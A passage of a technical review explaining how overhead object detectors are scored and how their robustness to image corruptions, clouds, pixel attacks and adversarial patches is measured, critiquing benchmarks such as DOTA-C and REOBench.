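# Measuring the adversarial robustness of aerial object detectors

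## How overhead detectors are scored and attacked

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. An overhead detector does this for images taken from above by a drone, an aircraft or a satellite. It mostly detects vehicles, ships, aircraft and buildings, and its users include city planners, farmers and disaster relief teams. Robustness is how much of a detector's ability remains when haze, blur or compression damages the image, or when someone alters the image or the scene to cause errors.

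Researchers measure robustness by comparing a detector's score on unaltered test images, called the clean score, with its score on altered copies of those images. The results for the same detector can vary widely depending on how researchers alter the images and how they score the detections.

### From boxes to a score

For every object it finds, a detector outputs a box, a class such as "ship", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Most detectors propose several overlapping boxes for the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much.

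Scoring starts with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that a predicted box and a true box share, divided by the area they cover together. If a predicted box of 100×100 pixels lies 20 pixels to the right of a true box of the same size, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A tester who requires an IoU of 0.5 would count this detection as correct, but one who requires 0.75 would not.

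Much of the field follows the scoring rules of COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, for which Piotr Dollar and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015) wrote the scoring code. For each class in each image, the code goes through the detections from most to least confident. It matches each one to the unmatched true box it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches the threshold. Each true box can be matched only once, so a second detection of the same car counts as false.

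Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector has found. Both change as one moves down the list of detections. Take four true objects and five detections, ranked by confidence, of which the third and fifth are wrong:

| Rank | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
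| 3 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, the height of the curve at any recall is the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or beyond, which removes the dip at rank 3. Each true object is worth a slice 0.25 wide. The first two slices have height 1, the next has height 0.75, and the object that the detector never found adds nothing:

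AP = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69

The wrong detection at rank 5 did not lower AP because it ranked below every correct one. An attack that fills an image with false boxes therefore lowers AP only if some of those boxes outrank correct ones, while an attack that makes the detector miss an object removes that object's contribution to AP regardless of ranking.

Scoring programs also measure the area in slightly different ways. COCO's code samples the curve at 101 recall values, which gives 0.691 in the example above. The older PASCAL VOC 2007 rule samples it at 11 and gives 0.682. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) uses the 2007 rule for DOTA, the best-known overhead dataset. A one-point gap between two papers may therefore come only from the scoring rule.

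AP is computed separately for each class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of those values, so every class counts equally, however many objects it has. In the latest version of DOTA that Ding and colleagues describe, small vehicles make up 1,235,658 of 1,793,658 objects (69%) but are only one of 18 classes. If an attack reduced the AP for small vehicles from 0.60 to zero and the AP for every other class stayed the same, mAP would fall by only 0.033.

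The score also depends on the IoU threshold. AP50 counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more. COCO's main score averages AP over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box with an IoU of 0.67 passes four of the ten. An attack that shifts boxes slightly without hiding objects can therefore barely change AP50 but greatly lower the averaged score.

Papers define "AP" and "mAP" differently. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "AP" for the mean over classes and "mAP" for the mean over thresholds. The drone paper *UAV Cognitive Semantic Communications Enabled by Knowledge Graph for Robust Object Detection* (2025) uses "mAP" for the mean of AP50 over classes. A reader has to check the thresholds before comparing an mAP of 60 in one paper with an mAP of 40 in another.

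COCO also reports AP separately by object size. AP-small covers objects with an area below 32×32 pixels, AP-medium covers those between 32×32 and 96×96, and AP-large covers anything larger. Because the limits apply to area, a ship 90 pixels long and 10 wide is "small", with an area of 900 pixels. According to *USB* (2021), a benchmark of detection across scales, COCO calculates area from the object's outline, while other datasets calculate it from the box. If the same ship lies diagonally, an upright box around it covers about 5,000 pixels, so the ship is "medium" by that measure.

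### What is different about overhead images

Three datasets supply most of the images in the studies that follow. The first version of DOTA, from *DOTA* (2017), has 2,806 aerial and satellite images with 188,282 objects in 15 classes, each marked with a four-cornered box that can be at any angle. DIOR has 23,463 images of 800×800 pixels, with objects in 20 classes. Its original boxes are upright, and a relabelled edition, DIOR-R, has rotated ones. VisDrone has about 10,000 drone images, with upright boxes around objects in ten classes.

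Scores on different versions of DOTA are not directly comparable. Version 1.5 uses the same images as version 1.0 but adds labels for objects under 10 pixels, and the number of labeled small vehicles rises from 48,891 to 242,276. A detector that ignored these objects would have lower recall on version 1.5 than on version 1.0.

Size is the most obvious difference from ordinary photographs. Frames from the Gaofen-2 satellite in DOTA usually measure around 29,200×27,620 pixels, far too large for a detector to process at once. Shrinking them would erase the cars, so researchers cut each frame into tiles. Ding and colleagues use tiles of 1024×1024 pixels that overlap their neighbours by 200 pixels, so any object narrower than the overlap appears whole in at least one tile. One Gaofen-2 frame yields over 1,200 tiles. Ding and colleagues then map the detections back to the full frame and run non-maximum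 suppression again to remove duplicates.

Tile size differs between papers. *Oriented RepPoints for Aerial Object Detection* (2021) uses the same 1024-pixel tiles, whereas *Oriented Object Detection in Aerial Images with Box Boundary-Aware Vectors* (2020) cuts DOTA into 600×600 tiles. If a robustness test computes the attack separately on each tile, the strips where tiles overlap are altered in two different ways. The attacked tiles then don't fit together into a single image, so a score on them is not quite a score on an attacked satellite image.

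Overhead scenes also contain many objects, most of them small. *AD-Det* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60.5% of VisDrone's objects are small by COCO's definition, about 19 points more than in COCO, and only 5.5% are large. An error of a few pixels lowers IoU much more for a small box than for a large one.

The standard COCO code can understate an attack's effect on crowded images because it keeps only the 100 most confident detections per class and image. Ding and colleagues report up to 1,000 objects in one DOTA tile. If a detector correctly finds 350 of the 400 cars in a car park and an attack hides 200 of those 350, 150 correct detections remain. The code counts 100 both before and after the attack, so recall for that tile does not change. Testers have to raise the cap to measure the loss.

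Objects seen from above point in every direction. An upright box around a diagonal ship is mostly water, and the upright boxes of ships moored side by side overlap so much that non-maximum suppression may delete correct detections. Rotated boxes solve this, but the scorer must then compute IoU between two tilted rectangles, which is sensitive to angle. For the 90×10-pixel ship, a box with the right centre and size but a heading 15 degrees off has an IoU of only about 0.27, which is a miss even under AP50. Scores for upright and rotated boxes therefore measure different tasks, and an attack may not lower them equally.

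Finally, the ground distance one pixel covers varies between images. In DOTA it ranges from 0.1 metres for images taken from aircraft to 0.81 for Gaofen-2, and up to 4.5 for some Google Earth images. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 wide covers about 810 pixels at 0.1 metres per pixel and about 12 at 0.81. Both count as small under COCO's rules. *USB* criticises COCO's three size bands as too coarse because "large" can mean 100 pixels across or 1,600, but for overhead work the coarseness of the small band seems to me the more serious defect.

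### Damage, pixel attacks and patches

The mildest tests use corruptions, which are image damage not designed to fool a detector. For example, *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) adds four kinds of noise, as well as fog, rain and snow, to overhead images. Testers often apply each corruption at several strengths, called severities, and report either mPC, the mean score over all corruptions and severities, or rPC, which is mPC divided by the score on clean images.

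In a pixel attack, an attacker computes a faint change to the image with the aim of causing errors. The change may touch every pixel, but a budget ε limits its size. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the usual rule is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

On the common scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each pixel value change by up to about 3% of the range, which most people would not notice.

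The standard way to find a harmful change within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack on image classifiers. It relies on the loss L, the number that training tries to make small and that grows with the network's errors. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the direction that increases the error, and then repeats one line:

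xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

Here y is the true boxes and classes, α is the step size and T is the number of steps. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so each value moves up or down by α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value of 100 can reach 108 in four steps, and later steps cannot raise it further. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step with α = ε. A PGD result means little without its budget, step size and step count, and the step count especially can change whether a detector appears robust.

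A detector's loss has parts for the position of the box, for the class and often for "objectness", the estimate that a box contains anything. An attacker can target any of these parts, whereas a classifier gives one answer per image and so has one obvious target. Nguyen and colleagues sort the outcomes into objects that vanish, objects that receive a wrong label, and boxes that appear where there is no object. Two papers that both report "PGD, ε = 8" may have attacked different parts of the loss.

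In a patch attack, the attacker places a visible pattern on or near the object, for example on the roof of a car. The patch is limited in size and position, but its pixels may take any value. To keep the pattern effective once printed, designers favour printable colours and optimise it over many simulated lighting conditions and viewing angles.

Patch papers often report an attack success rate instead of AP, but they define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite a definition under which an attack succeeds only if the detector outputs no boxes anywhere in the image. On a tile with 200 cars, an attack that hid 199 of them would count as a failure. A paper that counts each hidden car as a success will report a far higher rate for the same pattern.

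These attacks also require different kinds of access. Changing every pixel requires access to the image file between the camera and the detector, while a patch requires access to the object. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to such tests, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the pixel budget is a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. Mei and colleagues note that faint changes to the whole image lose their effect once a camera has to capture them, so that inference is easier to accept for an attacker who can edit files than for one who can only paint a rooftop.

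### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the tested detector, including its internal weights, and computes the gradient on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change to the image on a different model and hopes that the tested detector has the same weaknesses. Transfer attacks are more realistic for an outsider but usually weaker. One of the classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy on small photographs under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. How well a transfer attack works also depends on how similar the two models are. A change computed on a detector with the same design but a different backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) is a harder test than one computed on an unrelated design, although both may be reported as "transfer".

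Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box setting because a model that resists a fully informed attacker will also resist an uninformed one, while the reverse is not always true.

Testing a detector that has a defence requires an adaptive attack as well as white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using everything there is to know about it. For example, a defence might round pixel values coarsely before detection. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so standard PGD has no direction to follow and fails. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, and may well succeed, because the defence blocks one search method but does not remove the images that fool the detector. Carlini and colleagues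 regard tests that ignore the defence in this way as "of very limited utility".

### An average and an upper bound

A corruption score averages a detector's performance over a list of image corruptions that the tester chose. Its main weakness is that it depends on this choice. For example, adding heavier fog to the list lowers the score even though the detector is the same. Once the list is fixed, the score is an ordinary statistical estimate, and more test images make it more precise.

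An attack score is meant to measure the worst case, the lowest score that any change within the budget could produce. Nobody can try every permitted change to an image with millions of pixel values, so the tester runs one attack and scores the detector on the altered images. Because those images are among the permitted ones, the score is an upper bound on worst-case performance, and the true worst case could be much lower. Further work can only lower this bound. For example, if mAP falls from 0.70 to 0.20 under PGD, the worst case is at most 0.20, and a better attack may later lower the bound to 0.05.

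A score from random trials and a score under attack cannot replace each other. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an adversary who searches for it may find it quickly.

Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the bound is not very loose in practice. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better. But they tested classifiers on tiny images, and the result may not hold for detectors on 1024×1024 tiles, which have over three million values to adjust, compared with 3,072 in a 32×32 colour image.

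*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for weak attacks. The test keeps most of the defended network, retrains its last layer so that a harmful change certainly exists within the budget, and runs the attack from the original evaluation on the result. An attack that misses this change is too weak to support any claim of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Earlier work had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. These failures show that peer review lets weak attacks through, but the failure rate can't be assumed to hold for detectors, because all 13 defences were for classifiers and, I would guess, were chosen partly because many were known to be weak.

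PGD can also understate a detector's vulnerability because it raises the loss rather than directly lowering AP. An attack can raise the loss by making hundreds of low-ranked false boxes slightly more confident, without lowering AP. Combining attacks is also harder for detectors than for classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* advises running several attacks and keeping the most damaging one for each image. This is simple for a classifier because accuracy is a mean over images. AP pools the detections from all images into one ranking, so individual images have no separate AP contributions, and the tester must choose the most damaging attack using a substitute such as the loss.

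A detector's score under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case score, so low scores are much more informative than high ones. A drop to 0.05 under a given budget shows that the detector is not robust at that budget, whatever later experiments find, but a score of 0.60 could mean that the detector is robust or that the attack was poor. Rankings are uncertain for the same reason. If one detector scores 0.40 and another 0.30 under the same attack, their worst-case scores could still be in the reverse order, because the attack may have come closer to the second detector's worst case.

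## DOTA-C and DOTA-Cloudy

He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, measured how much ordinary image damage lowers the scores of aerial object detectors. They made two damaged sets from the 937 test images of DOTA version 1.0. DOTA-C applies 19 types of corruption, each at five severities, and DOTA-Cloudy adds clouds cut from real satellite images.

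The 19 corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. Four are noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), and five are blur (defocus, glass, motion, zoom and Gaussian). Another five count as weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness and spatter). The last five are "digital" (contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression and saturation).

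He and colleagues trained eleven detectors on clean images and damaged only the test images. Six are two-stage detectors, which first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify them. The other five are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes directly. All but one use ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, as their backbone.

They corrupted each test image whole and only then cut it into 1024×1024 tiles, so neighbouring tiles show the same damage where they overlap.

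### How the clouds got into the images

Sharp overhead images with both real clouds and labelled objects are hard to find, so He and colleagues moved clouds from one image to another. They took ten scenes from the Landsat 8 satellite, combined the red, green and blue bands, and cropped 30 cloudy pieces of 1024×1024 pixels. They then transferred the clouds in three steps.

First, they subtract a threshold Γ from every pixel of the cloudy piece C and set negative results to zero. Ground is usually darker than cloud, so most of it disappears:

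D = max(C − Γ, 0)

The subtraction also dims the clouds. The second step multiplies what is left by a constant that restores its total brightness:

K = D × (sum of C over all pixels where D is not zero) / (sum of D)

Finally, they blend the cloud layer K into a clean image J:

S = J × (255 − K) + 0.95 × K

The units are consistent if J ranges from 0 to 1 and K from 0 to 255. The factor 0.95 stands for light scattered by the atmosphere.

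Suppose Γ is 100 and the piece has two cloud pixels, with values 160 and 200. Subtracting Γ leaves 60 and 100, and multiplying these by the constant, 360/160 = 2.25, gives cloud-layer values of 135 and 225. Like real clouds, this layer hides objects by reducing contrast. Two spots on the ground with brightness 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 51 levels in the clean image, but by only 24 under the thinner cloud and 6 under the thicker one.

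The procedure treats any ground brighter than Γ, such as a white roof or a salt flat, as cloud. A more serious weakness is that Landsat 8 records these bands at 30 metres per pixel, far coarser than any image in DOTA, and He and colleagues describe no rescaling. A cloud three kilometres wide covers 100 Landsat pixels, which without rescaling would span only 81 metres on a DOTA image at 0.81 metres per pixel. At that resolution, a real cloud would more often cover a whole tile or miss it altogether.

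### mPC and rPC

The two summary scores come from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, who adapted ImageNet-C to detectors for everyday photographs and street scenes. In the form He and colleagues use, they are

mPC = (1/19) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s AP50(c, s)

rPC = mPC / AP50(clean)

where c runs over the corruptions and s over the severities. Each detector's mPC is thus the mean of 95 separate AP50 scores.

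The original definition of mPC averages 15 corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues set aside four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that developers could tune their detectors on them and keep the 15 for the final test. He and colleagues average all 19, which leaves no separate corruptions for tuning. Including the extra four also raises the scores a little, because they are milder than the rest. ReDet, the strongest of the eleven detectors, has an mPC of 45.9 over all 19 corruptions and would have 44.6 over the original 15.

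DOTA-Cloudy has no severity levels, so its score is a single AP50, which He and colleagues also divide by the clean score.

### What the detectors lost

The table gives AP50 for four of the eleven detectors. RoI Transformer and Oriented R-CNN are widely used two-stage designs, and Rotated RetinaNet is a simple one-stage design. ReDet builds on RoI Transformer but uses a backbone whose features rotate with the image.

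| | ReDet | RoI Transformer | Oriented R-CNN | Rotated RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 68.4 |
| Zoom blur | 18.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.7 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| JPEG compression | 52.4 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 46.4 |
| Fog | 63.1 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 47.9 |
| Clouds (DOTA-Cloudy) | 66.2 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 55.1 |
| Brightness | 70.5 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| mPC | 45.9 | 39.9 | 40.7 | 37.3 |
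| rPC | 59.9% | 52.5% | 53.7% | 54.6% |

Even ReDet loses 40% of its clean score on average. The type of damage matters far more than the choice of detector. The eleven detectors differ by at most nine points in mPC, while any single detector's scores under zoom blur and brightness differ by at least 45 points. Noise is the worst group overall, and under it the detectors keep between 27% and 35% of their clean scores.

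Clouds harm detection comparatively little. Unlike the other corruptions, they leave parts of the image untouched, and in those parts He and colleagues found almost the same detections as on clean images. The score therefore depends heavily on how much of each image the clouds cover, which the paper does not report. A detector that keeps 80% of its AP50 might detect objects well through thin cloud, or it might only be finding the objects that no cloud covers.

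He and colleagues credit ReDet's lead to its treatment of rotation. But its lead over RoI Transformer is 13.9 points in fog and 11.8 under reduced contrast, and only 0.9 under JPEG compression. Fog does not rotate anything, so it is odd that the benefit is largest there. Their backbone experiments suggest a different explanation. When they gave RoI Transformer a ConvNeXt-T backbone, a newer convolutional network with no special treatment of rotation, its fog score rose from 49.2 to 63.5, slightly above ReDet's. The choice of backbone clearly matters in fog, but the benefit need not come from handling rotation.

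These experiments put eight backbones into the same detector:

| Backbone | Parameters | Clean AP50 | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 26M | 76.1 | 39.9 | 52.5% |
| ResNet101 | 45M | 74.3 | 38.8 | 52.2% |
| ResNet152 | 60M | 75.1 | 39.5 | 52.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28M | 75.0 | 47.8 | 63.8% |
| Swin-T | 28M | 77.5 | 43.4 | 56.0% |
| Swin-S | 50M | 77.1 | 44.5 | 57.8% |
| Swin-B | 88M | 77.7 | 45.1 | 58.0% |
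| Swin-L | 197M | 77.7 | 47.8 | 61.5% |

Switching to ConvNeXt-T lowers the score by about one point on clean images but raises it by eight on damaged ones, a larger gain than any change of detector achieves. Anyone who tested only on clean images would have rejected it. Larger ResNets give no improvement, although Michaelis and colleagues found that a larger ResNet did help on COCO.

He and colleagues conclude that more capacity makes Swin, a family of transformer backbones, more robust, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. mPC rises by 1.7 points from Swin-T to Swin-B, which use the same pre-training data. The larger gain, 2.7 points from Swin-B to Swin-L, coincides with a switch to a much bigger pre-training set.

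The scores for single corruptions need checking before reuse. In the paper's breakdown by backbone, the rows for Swin-T and Swin-S agree in 18 of 19 columns. The Swin-S row averages 44.54, matching that model's stated mPC, but the Swin-T row averages 44.43 against a stated mPC of 43.38. Someone most likely copied the Swin-S row into the Swin-T row, so the Swin-T breakdown is best ignored. The text also gives the one-stage detector S²A-Net an AP50 of 73.9 under cloud, but that is its clean score, and the correct figure in the table is 59.3.

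### Two scores, two rankings

RoI Transformer scores higher than Oriented R-CNN on clean images (76.1 against 75.7) but lower on corrupted ones (39.9 against 40.7). Oriented R-CNN has both the higher mPC and the higher rPC, but for other pairs the two metrics give sharply different rankings. Of the eleven detectors, Rotated RetinaNet has the lowest mPC and the second-highest rPC, while RoI Transformer has the fifth-highest mPC and the lowest rPC. Yet RoI Transformer scores higher than Rotated RetinaNet on clean images, under cloud, and on 18 of the 19 corruptions, trailing only on Gaussian noise, by 0.2 points.

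This is because rPC divides by the clean score, so the same score on corrupted images gives a higher rPC when the clean score is lower. A change can even raise a detector's rPC while making it worse on both clean and corrupted images. When He and colleagues added randomly rotated images to Rotated RetinaNet's training, its clean score fell from 68.4 to 66.4 and its mPC from 37.3 to 36.5, but its rPC rose from 54.6% to 54.9%.

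rPC can also rise when a detector has become no better at resisting corruption. Michaelis and colleagues tested the detector Faster R-CNN on COCO with a weak and a strong backbone. Corruption lowered the two scores by almost the same number of points (from 36.3 to 18.2 and from 41.3 to 23.4), but rPC was 50% with the weak backbone and 57% with the strong one. If corruption takes a fixed number of points d from a clean score P, then rPC = 1 − d/P, which rises with P.

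Michaelis et al. rank detectors by mPC and report rPC only as extra information. That is the right priority for choosing a detector, because mPC at least measures what the detector still finds. He et al. call a higher rPC "better robustness", and by that standard Rotated RetinaNet would be the second most robust of the eleven detectors.

Many of the gaps are also small enough to be due to chance. Ten of the eleven rPC values lie between 52.5% and 54.6%, and He and colleagues give one score per detector, without error bars. For *AegisBench*, a test of detectors that search for missing people from drones, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained one detector three times with different random seeds. Its recall ranged from 0.874 to 0.891 on clean images but from 0.184 to 0.234 on darkened ones. If training runs differ more on damaged images than on clean ones, the 0.8-point mPC gap between Oriented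 R-CNN and RoI Transformer is weak evidence that either is better. ReDet's lead of more than four points is much less likely to be due to chance.

### What equal weights assume

mPC would predict a detector's average performance in use if all 19 corruptions and all severity levels were equally common, but they never are in real operations. Zoom blur counts for as much as fog, although it imitates a camera moving rapidly towards its subject, which a satellite never does. Frost, which imitates ice crystals in front of the lens, also counts for as much as fog. mPC leaves out clouds, which He and colleagues call a primary factor in the quality of aerial images. It also leaves out darkness, because the brightness corruption only lightens images.

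The choice of corruptions also gives some kinds of damage more weight in the average. Four of the 19 are types of noise, and they account for about 40% of Oriented R-CNN's advantage over RoI Transformer. RoI Transformer does better on five corruptions: motion blur, snow, spatter, elastic transform and JPEG compression. For a drone operator whose main problems are camera shake and compressed video, the relevant corruptions are motion blur and JPEG compression. RoI Transformer averages 47.1 on those two and Oriented R-CNN averages 46.5, the reverse of the published ranking.

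He and colleagues publish scores for single corruptions for all eleven detectors, so users can avoid the problem by weighting those scores by how often each corruption occurs in their own images. They can't also weight by severity, because each published score is already an average over the five severity levels.

### Severities made for small photographs

The original code's PyPI page, *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, specifies an input of 224×224 pixels. At least some of the corruption strengths depend on image size. For example, YAMLE, a software library that includes a copy of the code, has separate noise levels for 64-pixel images. Michaelis and colleagues rewrote the functions to accept images of any size, but a severity of 3 may still affect a large overhead image differently from a 224×224 one.

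Zoom blur averages an image with slightly enlarged copies of itself, so it smears larger images across more pixels. Enlarging by 10% moves a point at the edge of a 224-pixel photograph by 11 pixels, and a point at the edge of a 4,000-pixel image by 200. Because He and colleagues corrupt the whole image before cutting it up, a car near the edge is smeared across many times its own length, while one at the centre hardly changes. This probably explains much of why detectors score lowest on zoom blur.

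The effect of a blur with a fixed width in pixels depends on the size of the object. In a typical ImageNet photograph, the object fills much of the frame, so mixing pixels five apart barely changes it. In an aerial image at 0.81 metres per pixel, a car is less than six pixels long, and the same blur merges it with the road.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each of the 19 corruptions changes COCO images. Converted to the 0 to 255 scale, its figures give a typical pixel error of about 19 for Gaussian noise at severity 1 and 75 at severity 5. JPEG compression at severity 5 has an error of only about 15, less than Gaussian noise at severity 1. The error does not always increase with severity. For elastic transform, which warps the image locally, it falls from about 59 at severity 2 to 30 at severity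 3.

Matching corruptions by pixel error would not make them equally hard for detectors. Fog changes pixel values far more than JPEG compression does, yet most of the eleven detectors score about the same under both. Michaelis and colleagues found a weak tendency for detectors to do better under corruptions with larger pixel errors, because fog and brightness shift the whole image but leave local shapes intact.

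Becker and colleagues point out that elastic transform also moves objects without moving their labels, so a detector can lose points for drawing a box in the right place. The DOTA-C scores are consistent with this. All eleven detectors score between 31.5 and 35.2 on elastic transform, and ReDet, which leads or nearly leads on everything else, scores below five of the others.

### The missing size split

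From an image with added snow, He and colleagues suggest that detectors miss objects and draw false boxes because they handle small objects poorly. They also observe that in cloudy images, detectors find large objects such as planes more reliably than small vehicles. Both remarks rest on example images. The paper does not report AP-small, AP-medium or AP-large. It also gives no scores by class, which would at least have allowed a comparison of planes with small vehicles.

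Michaelis and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that Faster R-CNN keeps 60% of its score on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs, but 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes, which contain many small objects. However, the two datasets also differ in their scenes, and the study used AP50 for PASCAL VOC and the stricter averaged AP for Cityscapes.

Outsiders cannot easily measure mPC on DOTA-C, because DOTA's organisers keep the test labels private. *CLIP-Guided Source-Free Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2024) criticises the need to send detections to DOTA's server and score each corruption separately. A full mPC needs 95 such evaluations, covering 19 corruptions at five severities. That paper therefore applied the same corruptions to DIOR, whose test labels are public, and pasted in the cloud images from DOTA-Cloudy. It used only severity 3, so a score on the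 resulting dataset, DIOR-C, is not an mPC as defined for DOTA-C.

### Milder damage in REOBench

The largest later test of this kind is by Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*. It applies 12 corruptions at five severities to DIOR's test images, with rotated boxes. The detectors all combine Oriented R-CNN with a large backbone pre-trained on overhead images, and there are eight of them. Since He and colleagues also tested Oriented R-CNN, with a ResNet50 backbone, the two benchmarks allow a rough comparison. The table shows the share of the clean score that remains, using RemoteCLIP ViT-L, the backbone with the highest average under corruption, for REOBench:

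| Damage | DOTA-C and DOTA-Cloudy | REOBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 91% |
| Gaussian blur | 59% | 91% |
| Motion blur | 56% | 89% |
| JPEG compression | 67% | 91% |
| Fog or haze | 68% | 95% |
| Clouds | 80% | 95% |

The REOBench results do not establish that the newer backbones have nearly solved the problem. REOBench's noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.08 of the pixel range, or about 10 to 20 levels, so its strongest noise is about as strong as the mildest in DOTA-C. Its Gaussian blur uses a window 3 to 11 pixels wide, and its motion blur spans 2 to 10 pixels. Haze blends the image with 20% to 60% white, JPEG quality runs from 30 down to 10, and the clouds are computer-generated patterns. The two benchmarks also use different images, and the newer backbones have had far more training. Nobody has run the same detector on both benchmarks, so we can't tell how much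 of the gap comes from each cause.

REOBench's overall average also includes results on rotated, shrunk and shifted images, with the boxes adjusted to match. Halving an image's scale makes objects smaller and is a fair test, but a 90-degree turn hardly damages an image taken from above. Shrinking is the hardest of the 12 corruptions for seven of the eight detectors. This is consistent with a weakness on small objects, but Li and colleagues don't report results by object size.

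They report the drop in points instead of rPC, and here too the best backbone depends on the measure used. GeoRSCLIP ViT-B, a small backbone, has the smallest drop, 5.47 points, but its average under corruption is also the lowest of the eight, at 54.7. RemoteCLIP ViT-L drops by 6.21 points but still averages 64.0 under corruption.

### Haze, sensors and darkness

Several newer tests cover fewer kinds of image damage and tie them more closely to real conditions. *NIRNet* (2025) introduces Hazy-DIOR, which, unlike DOTA-Cloudy, grades clouds by severity. On Hazy-DIOR, a detector designed for cloudy images scores 2.16 points higher in mAP and 2.56 points higher in rPC than Oriented R-CNN. Removing haze before detection does not always help. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) reports that the weaker haze-removal programs lowered AP by 3 to 8 points on HazyDet, a set of hazy drone images with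 383,000 labelled objects.

Other researchers set blur and noise to match real satellite cameras. *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) finds that image damage typical of a satellite sensor lowers a small detector's AP50 on DIOR by 2.6%, and much heavier damage lowers it by 8.6%. *RSPDBench* (2026), a benchmark for general Earth-observation models, sets its mildest noise at about the level allowed by the Sentinel-2 satellites' specification. Given such small losses in AP50, the heavy noise in DOTA-C seems more useful as a stress test than as a prediction of accuracy on real satellite images.

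*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) varies blur, noise and ground distance per pixel in 47 satellite scenes with more than 24,000 ships. Blur and noise together did more harm than either alone for all three detectors tested. DOTA-C and REOBench apply one corruption at a time, so they cannot show this effect. Going from one metre per pixel to two lowered the AP50 of the detector YOLOv5s by 6.7 points on average. But the study retrained the detectors for every setting, so its results measure how much information the damaged images still contain. DOTA-C's results also reflect how poorly detectors handle corruptions absent from their training, which is one more reason to expect larger losses there.

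AegisBench, the drone benchmark for finding missing people, comes closest to testing detectors as rescuers would use them. It applies nine kinds of image damage, including smoke, dust, rain and low light, at three severities defined where possible by a physical quantity. Vinaykumar and Kamasani fix each detector's confidence threshold on clean images, as an operator must before a flight, and report recall. At the darkest setting, which they compare to dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone in either of two datasets. One of them also found only 2 of 759 people in real night images from VisDrone, although those are city scenes unlike the images it was trained on.

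Severity is hard to define for image corruptions. Smoke and dust reduce contrast almost equally at the top severity, but in one dataset the detector YOLOv11 had a recall of 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. Motion blur scales with image size, so at the top severity it is 100 pixels long in the HERIDAL dataset's large images and 16 pixels long in SARD's small ones. With that blur, the detectors found at most 0.3% of people in HERIDAL and between 33% and 48% in SARD, though most people in both datasets are medium-sized by COCO's definition. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore recommend reporting image and target size with every blur score. They don't split their own results by size, and only 5 of the 337 people in HERIDAL's test images are small by COCO's definition.

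## The Mei et al. benchmark of twenty detectors

Mei and colleagues tested detectors against both accidental damage and deliberate attack, whereas DOTA-C and REOBench measure only accidental damage. They trained twenty detectors on DOTA and scored them on images with seven kinds of noise and weather. They also attacked the detectors with four kinds of patch. In the "digital" tests they pasted the patches into image files, and in the "physical" tests they printed the patches and photographed them together with scale-model aircraft.

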